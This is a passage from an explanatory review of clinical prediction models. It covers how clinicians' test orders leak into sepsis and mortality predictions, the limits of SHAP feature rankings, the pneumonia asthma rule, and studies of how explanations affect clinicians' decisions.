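Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, returned to the same hospital with 77,582 admissions from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Their label combined two American definitions, one for public health surveillance and one that the government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off and calculated the AUROC, then repeated this with other cut-offs:

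| Scores counted up to | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The end of the stay | 0.87 |
| The time the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| The first order for intravenous fluids | 0.61 |
| The first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| The first blood culture order | 0.53 |
| The first diagnostic order (lactate or blood culture) | 0.49 |
| The first of any of these orders | 0.47 |

In 84.8% of the sepsis admissions, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria. Lactate was the first order in 47.1% of them. Before any of the orders were placed, the model's alerts flagged 20% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients flagged, 5% went on to have sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% among all admissions, so choosing patients at random would have worked about as well.

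An earlier cut-off also leaves less data, which could lower the AUROC even without leakage. The records of patients with sepsis held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits, with no orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So 0.09 of the Epic model's loss seems to come from predicting earlier with less data, and the other 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much it relied on the orders.

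Taking each patient's highest score also affects these figures, because patients with more scores have more chances of a high one. Epic's model produced a score every 20 minutes. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, enough time for about 15 scores. The median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, enough for about 258. Over whole stays, however, patients with sepsis have more chances of a high score, because their median stay was 268 hours.

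Lichtner measured this effect by giving each patient without sepsis an artificial end point, taken from the onset time of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis. This raised the AUROC for highest scores by 0.04 in MIMIC-IV and 0.08 in Berlin. A correction of that size would raise Kamran's AUROC of 0.47 to between 0.51 and 0.55, which is still close to guessing.

### Results for the newer version

Epic released a second version in 2022, a boosted-tree model that hospitals can adjust to their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and also repeated the comparison with clinicians' first orders for antibiotics, lactate or cultures:

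| Health system | AUROC before the sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before the first order (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 |

The warning times cover only patients the model correctly flagged. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at all four systems, so these orders do not account for most of the new version's accuracy. The new version also did better than the original at every site, including in the period before clinicians acted.

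The gap between 0.47 and 0.80 at Michigan probably overstates the improvement. Wong and colleagues included patients who went home from the emergency department, and the median stay for Michigan patients without sepsis was about 17 hours. Many of these patients are easy to rank as low risk and have little time to reach a high score. The original model's AUROCs were also higher in this kind of population, from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems.

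The new version still needs a test order before it works well. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores in the first hour unless a complete blood count result is available. The analysis excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the new version's measured performance can depend on whether it is evaluated by patient or by prediction. They studied 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area while the model ran without alerting staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. It averaged 0.62 when they checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and the number of false alerts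 for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues imitated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis can mute a later, useful alert. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, but with different rules and locally adjusted models, and found higher AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Neither hour-by-hour test excluded the scores that followed clinicians' first orders.

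### Predicting from clinicians' actions alone

Sepsis may be an extreme case because of its label. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues examined broader outcomes with billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The records list what the staff did on the first day, such as tests, drugs and procedures, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers fitted a neural network to these charges and compared it with a published model that used full electronic records:

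| Outcome | AUROC, charges | AUROC, full records | Share of AUROC above 0.5 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

The charges model had some disadvantages compared with the published model. It used data from only the calendar day of admission, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed half an hour of data, while the published model had a full 24 hours. It also had to work across 973 hospitals, while the published model was tuned to two.

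The 87% reflects more than test orders. Charges include treatments, and the network also received the patient's age, type of insurance and route of admission, which predict death whether or not a clinician suspects anything. The two models also covered different patients. The figures do not show that the full-record model depends on clinicians' actions, because the two kinds of information overlap, as counts and measured values did in MIMIC-IV.

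Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose using the charges model as a benchmark. Anyone who claims a model can guide individual decisions should first show that it beats one built from clinicians' actions alone. They also see a use for disagreements between two models. If, after a lung scan, a model of the doctor's actions predicts low risk but a model that interprets the scan predicts high risk, either the scan model is wrong or the doctor has missed something, and someone should look again.

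They warn that a model that relies on orders can also confuse the doctor. A doctor may order a test for a dangerous condition, get a normal result and rule the condition out, while the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered. In the lactate example, a patient with a normal result has a predicted risk of 15%, above the average of 11.5%. The 15% is correct for such patients as a group, but the doctor may take it as new evidence against the normal result, even though it comes from the doctor's own decision to test.

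### Leaks in SHAP rankings

A SHAP ranking can reveal leakage that an accuracy figure does not show. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (Grout, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used American records to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of one of several diseases in the next three years. For hypertension, drugs for high blood pressure ranked highly. The patients taking them probably had hypertension already but lacked a diagnosis code. The researchers had meant to exclude such patients, but misspelt drug names and coding errors let some through.

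Removing these patients and refitting the model lowered the AUROC only from 0.924 to 0.922, a change too small to have drawn anyone's attention without the drug names.

Other features in the study are harder to judge. Chest X-rays ranked high for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that doctors often investigate with an X-ray. The X-ray could be part of the path to diagnosis, or it could mark a smoker with frequent chest infections who will develop COPD later. The ranking does not show which, though a gap of a year between the last input and the first counted diagnosis would help. The published dates also raise doubt because they put the end of the input period in December 2018, after the prediction period starts in January 2018, although the article elsewhere gives a cut-off of 1 January 2018 for part of the training.

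A clinician checked the top features and suggested changes, and the researchers refitted the models until the clinician was satisfied. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it means the published lists are plausible partly because of the review, so their plausibility is not independent evidence that the models are sound.

In *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care*, Viswanadham, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage. They predicted whether clinicians would prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at 20,373 visits by patients who qualified for one. Most inputs came from audit logs, which record every screen a clinician opens and for how long. With the log of the whole visit, the AUROC was 0.87. Time spent changing the order list ranked second among the features, with 10.9% of total SHAP credit. Prescribing a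 statin changes that list, so this feature may partly record the outcome.

The researchers then cut off each log at the decision and refitted the model. The inbox activities that had ranked first, fourth and sixth dropped out of the top ten, as did time spent changing the order list. How often the clinician returned to linking a diagnosis to an order or visit now ranked first, with 10.5% of the credit. On average, the number of active diagnoses now lowered the predicted chance of a statin instead of raising it.

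The AUROC rose to 0.95, although removing leaked information should make prediction harder. The cut-off rule may explain the rise. Logs of visits with a statin order ended at that order, while nearly all the others ended when the clinician first opened a medication order screen. Any step between opening that screen and placing an order could therefore appear only in the statin visits, and linking a diagnosis to an order is probably such a step. If so, the shortened logs leak more than the full ones. The new top feature also seems more clinically relevant than "order list changed", so a reader of the ranking would be less likely to question it.

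A fairer rule would cut off both groups' data at an event that does not depend on the outcome, such as the first order screen, or after a fixed number of minutes. Sepsis studies face the same difficulty because patients without sepsis have no onset time, which is why Lichtner assigned them one.

### Using nurses' suspicion on purpose

The CONCERN early-warning system counts nurses' extra checks and comments, using clinicians' suspicion as a signal rather than treating it as contamination. Rossetti et al. start from the fact that other staff rarely read the concerns nurses record. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records have no equally visible flag, and CONCERN is an attempt to provide one.

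Such a system could alert the doctor about the man on the general ward at 9 am, when only the nurse is worried. The nurse's extra readings count as leakage under the stricter rule for inputs, even though they are new information to the doctor. Whether an alert adds to what a clinician already suspects therefore depends on which clinician receives it.

The researchers tested CONCERN in a cluster-randomised trial, in which groups of patients, rather than individuals, are randomly assigned to receive the new system or not. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes the plan for a trial with two study sites, three phases and a one-year period. The aim was to reduce deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days.

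In results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients whose care teams saw the CONCERN score had a lower risk of death and shorter stays than patients under usual care, but a higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The increase was contrary to the trial's plan, but it would be expected if staff responded to warnings by moving patients sooner. *Nurses as guardians of time*, a later article on the care of older patients, treats the trial as evidence that nursing observation can predict deterioration in real time.

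The lower risk of death is the strongest part of this evidence, because transfers and discharges are decisions the score is supposed to influence. A comparison with usual care doesn't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' documentation. A prominent display of vital signs might also have prompted doctors to visit patients sooner, and staff could see whether their unit had the system. The score may be too low on a short-staffed ward, where nurses have less time to comment.

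### When alerts change the record

Once staff respond to alerts, the alerts affect the data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that a doctor whose patient has a normal test but a high predicted risk may order more tests to find out why. Those orders go into the record, and a model that treats orders as a sign of danger may raise its risk estimate again.

Sepsis alerts can also change the label. Suppose a model running silently would flag 100 patients, of whom 15 develop sepsis by the research definition. Another 20 have a SOFA rise for some other reason, such as bleeding, but nobody suspects an infection. If the alerts are switched on and doctors respond with cultures and antibiotics for half of those 20, ten more patients meet the definition. The share of correct alerts then rises from 15% to 25% for the same patients.

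Successful treatment has the opposite effect and lowers the share of correct alerts. If early antibiotics prevent the SOFA rise in five of the original 15 patients, those five no longer meet the definition, and their alerts count as false. The share is then 20%, which does not measure either errors or the benefit of treatment.

Wong and colleagues collected their data while the new version was setting off real alerts, which they accept may have inflated its accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after its introduction, but this is only partly reassuring because added and prevented cases can cancel out. The earlier rate may also include cases that alerts had created, because all four systems had used the original model for alerts. The silent test in Boston is more reassuring. Its AUROC of 0.86 for highest scores lies within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems,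 which suggests that alerts did not create most of the model's apparent accuracy.

Feedback can also pass from one model to the next. Each health system adjusted the new version to its own past records before using it. If those records date from the years when the original model was in use, some of the culture and antibiotic orders in them were responses to its alerts. A SHAP ranking of a model that uses such orders would measure their contribution to its predictions without showing whether a doctor's suspicion or an earlier alert had prompted them.

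Wong and colleagues say the ideal test would have run both versions silently at the same time. The hospitals could not do this because they depended on the alerts to care for patients.

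## What can a clinician conclude from a list of top features?

Suppose the ICU in the lactate example publishes its ranking, with "ordered" in first place and "high" in second. A reader could take that first place to mean that the model uses the order, that an order predicts death, that an order reflects something in the patient's body, or that changing it would help the patient. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

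| Claim | Evidence it needs | The "ordered" column |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses this column | Change the column and rerun the fitted model | True, since switching it moves the prediction by 10 points |
| The column predicts the outcome | Refit without it and compare accuracy | True, since the AUROC falls from 0.728 to 0.640 |
| The quantity reflects physiology | Know why staff recorded it, or measure everyone | Unknown, since it depends on why doctors ordered the test |
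| Changing it would help the patient | A randomised trial, or a comparison of patients who are otherwise alike | No evidence |

For a patient with a normal result, cancelling the order would lower the predicted risk from 15% to 5% without making the patient healthier.

A SHAP ranking is direct evidence only of how much the model relies on each column. A column can rank high without improving accuracy, as the one recording whether a patient had an ECG did. A quantity can also reflect physiology and still be the wrong thing to treat. For example, a drug that only cleared lactate from the blood could leave the cause of the high lactate untouched.

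### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods tested produced if-then rules, and one rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death. These patients did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well.

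The rule would have been dangerous because the project planned to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed. Suppose that 5 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and that 20 would die at home. A model fitted to the hospital's records correctly gives them a risk of 5%. If doctors sent them home because of that figure, 15 more of every 100 would die.

The first two claims hold for asthma, which is a lung disease. But the direction of its effect in the model came from the care that asthma prompted. The SHAP values of a feature that describes the patient's body can therefore reflect clinicians' decisions, just as those of a count do.

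The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

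Caruana and colleagues later studied 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom died, using a model that people can read directly. It adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so its graphs show exactly what it computes. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model also gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which a developer could fix by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph.

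The other graphs exposed more problems, some of which came from decisions about measurement:

- Most patients had a blood urea nitrogen of 0, the code for a test that staff had not done or had assumed was normal. These patients had a lower predicted risk, which suggested to Caruana and colleagues that doctors tend to skip the test in people who look healthy.
- Heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently coded every normal rate as 0.
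- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.
- The predicted risk jumped at about age 86. One possible reason is that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump may also be an artefact of the fitting.

A bar chart of SHAP values would have shown bars labelled "heart rate" and "blood urea nitrogen" without revealing any of this.

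Deleting a feature's graph after fitting leaves the others unchanged. But refitting the model without the asthma column might shift some of asthma's effect to the chronic lung disease feature, much as the lactate result absorbed part of the test order's coefficient.

Caruana and colleagues also built a model of readmission within 30 days from 3,956 features. For one patient with a predicted risk of about 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of its treatment. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Setting those six terms to zero would lower the predicted risk to 73%, but nobody would withhold chemotherapy for that reason. The drugs indicate that the patient's cancer may be responding badly to treatment. Caruana and colleagues state that the model is not causal and leave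 medical experts to work out the reasons behind its terms.

### Theoretical limits of SHAP values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that dividing credit fairly among features is not the same as measuring their importance. The lactate example showed two of their objections, that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on patients who could not exist and that a duplicate column changes the ranking under conditional SHAP.

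Another objection is that SHAP compares a patient with a base value that may match no real case. In the lactate example the base value is 11.5%, but every patient has a predicted risk of 5%, 15% or 40%. A doctor is more likely to ask why this patient is at 15% when the untested patient in the next bed is at 5%. With that untested patient as the reference, the order gets +10 points and the normal result gets zero. With the whole population as the reference, the order gets +6 and the normal result gets −2.5.

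A positive SHAP value also does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with $x=1$ gets an output of 2 and a SHAP value of +2, but 2 is the maximum output, so raising or lowering $x$ would reduce it.

Models that multiply their inputs cause a different problem. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, the average output stays at zero until every input is fixed. The last input to enter therefore gets all the credit, and because each is last equally often, they all end up with equal shares. Inputs of 1, 1 and 10 give an output of 10, and each gets 3.33, although one is ten times as large as the others.

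Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP values have a clear meaning in some narrow settings. In an additive model with independent features, for example, the values match the usual interpretation of a coefficient.

#### An irrelevant feature with credit

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction, and can rank it above a relevant one. The small decision tree in the lactate example shows a mild case of this. For a patient with a high result, the order cannot affect the prediction, but interventional SHAP still gives the order +3 points and the result +25.5.

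Whether this is an error depends on the question. If somebody knows only that a doctor ordered the test, the order does raise the expected risk, and SHAP averages over such states of partial knowledge. But a clinician who has the high result knows more than that. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in hospital models.

#### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the problem with direction. The result covers every method that, like SHAP, is both complete (another term for locally accurate) and linear. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method explains each function separately.

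An invented example shows the difficulty. Two models have lactate as their only input, and equal numbers of patients have each level:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 4% | 6% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Risk in model B | 4% | 6% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Both models predict an average risk of 14% and a risk of 20% for a patient with a lactate of 4, so that patient's lactate has a SHAP value of +6 points in both. Raising lactate from 4 to 5 increases the predicted risk by 10 points in model A and lowers it by 10 points in model B. Model B's surprising drop could occur if a hospital sent everyone with a lactate of 5 straight to intensive care.

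By the theorem, for any two ways a model might behave near a patient's value for a feature, there are models that behave in each way and give that feature the same SHAP value. A clinician who sees only the SHAP value cannot tell these models apart. In the worst case, the clinician does no better than guessing, so a rule that used SHAP values to flag 70% of the models that respond to a feature would also wrongly flag at least 70% of those that do not.

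The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around the patient's own and that the reference population includes values further away. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks can. Linear models don't meet the second assumption, and SHAP describes them correctly. A missingness indicator doesn't meet the first because it has only two values, but a count that runs from zero to several hundred probably does.

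A worst-case theorem does not show how often SHAP misleads in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them from hospitals. They tested whether SHAP could be used to predict if raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, the slope of the model at the example's own value, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

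This does not conflict with the earlier check on the MIMIC-IV network, which replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, much like the comparison SHAP makes. Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small changes from the patient's own value, which is closer to what a clinician considering treatment would want to know.

Their alternative is to query the model directly by changing the value, running the model again and repeating. For a single feature, $n$ random tries detect an effect with probability

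$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

where ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, and $L$ limits how steep the model can be. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and $L$ = 1, each try has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five tries reach 92%. The method never flags a feature that has no effect. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs, because the chance per try falls to 0.4¹⁰.

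In a hospital table, such a query has to change all of a test's columns together, since raising the maximum without changing the mean may be impossible. The answer still describes only the model. For example, querying the pneumonia model would have confirmed that adding asthma lowers the predicted risk.

#### Ties between correlated columns

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Equally accurate models can divide the weight between duplicate columns differently, as in the lactate example, so a ranking that is faithful to one model may be wrong for another. Leaving such columns tied avoids this conflict.

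### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that failures of current explanation methods can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Until suitable methods exist, they recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar argument from Babic and colleagues, who say after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a model works.

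The asthma rule is the best counterexample to this position. Validation would have missed it because the pattern also held in the test patients, so a model that used it looked more accurate. Testing at another hospital would probably have missed it too if that hospital also sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care. A trial of the model in use could have exposed the fault, but only after the model had put patients at risk. In the hypertension study, the ranking similarly exposed misspelt drug names, an error that barely affected the AUROC.

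This reply has limits. Caruana and colleagues read the model itself, but a SHAP plot is a summary and can hide a curve's shape. People also find only the faults that surprise them. They noticed asthma because it contradicted medical knowledge, but they overlook a leak that looks plausible. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork in a company where managers judged a model useful because its top features matched their intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist said that such models use "a lot of complex math" that people may not fully understand.

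The two sides are mostly talking about different users. Ghassemi and colleagues object to using explanations to support decisions about individual patients, while the asthma rule shows that explanations can help developers, who have time to investigate an odd feature and can change the model.

### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians tend to like SHAP plots. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study of cardiovascular professionals, many participants felt that the plots agreed with their clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it did. Another did not know what a SHAP value is. A brief explanation cleared up most of the confusion over axis labels and units. Participants also wanted the plots to show normal ranges.

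A match between a model's top features and what a clinician expects is weak evidence that the model is sound. For example, doctors order NT-proBNP when they suspect heart failure. If a model's NT-proBNP column also records whether anyone ordered the test, its high rank may partly reflect doctors' ordering habits.

Clinicians can like an explanation without making better decisions with it. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two other methods by asking ten clinicians for their perceptions and preferences. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. In another experiment, people who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

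Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured decisions directly, but they used photographs of skin conditions, so their results apply only loosely to rankings of hospital data. They randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to see the AI's prediction and confidence alone, with a heat map of the image, with similar images, or with a written explanation from a language model. Each physician diagnosed 12 cases, and the AI was right in about 79% of them.

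Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. Chance could account for the 8.1-point gap, because its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. Zewe nevertheless reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the study, that clinicians performed best with no explanation.

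Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and medical students given the same task relied on the AI more. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could hardly have dropped much.

The written explanations helped in one respect. The correlation between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with these explanations.

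Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. They did much better on this task without help, at 69.7%, and so had more to lose. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
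| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more persuasive the display, the more it helped when the AI was right and the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the written explanation would beat the prediction alone only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they gave correct answers only where the AI was correct. Showing physicians the AI's suggestion and written explanation before they made their own diagnosis raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points but made no clear difference to final accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

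That advice works less well in intensive care when the model uses test orders. The AI in this experiment saw only the photograph, so its agreement with a physician was an independent second opinion. If a doctor commits first by ordering lactate, the agreement of a model that uses test orders partly reflects the doctor's own order.

### How to report a ranking

Researchers sometimes add a warning to their SHAP results. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* calls its ranking hypothesis-generating and specific to the model, and not definitive evidence of a stable biological hierarchy. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, which uses MIMIC data, cautions that people can misread SHAP values without training and acknowledges that nobody tested how clinicians would use them. A warning in the discussion does little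 for a reader who looks only at the chart, so the essential facts belong beside it:

- whether each column records a result, a decision to measure, or both
- the SHAP version, the reference patients and the years they come from, and whether the values are in log-odds or percentage points
- what the table stores for a test that nobody did, and how many patients lacked the test
- the accuracy of the model after refitting without the measurement-process features, and of a model with those features alone
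- how the ranking changed across several fitted models, with ties where the order was unstable

If the reference patients date from before a change in testing habits, an order column can look more important than it is, as happened when the example hospital began testing everyone.

For the lactate model, a chart that followed these rules could carry the following table:

| Column | What it records | Mean absolute SHAP | AUROC after refitting without it |
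|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate ordered | A doctor's decision to test | 0.048 | 0.640 |
| Lactate high | The result, stored as normal if there was no test | 0.045 | 0.692 |

A note underneath would add that the AUROC with both columns is 0.728, that 600 of the 1,000 patients had no test, and that the values are interventional SHAP values on the probability scale, with all 1,000 patients as the reference. A reader could then see that the top feature records a decision by staff, that the model loses accuracy without either column, and that the gap between the two SHAP values is small. The reader still could not tell why the doctors ordered the test, so the third claim would remain unresolved.

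The same labels would help at the bedside. For a patient with a normal lactate, the display could list +6 points under "what staff did" and −2.5 under "what the test showed". The doctor who ordered the test knows why they ordered it and can judge whether that reason still applies.
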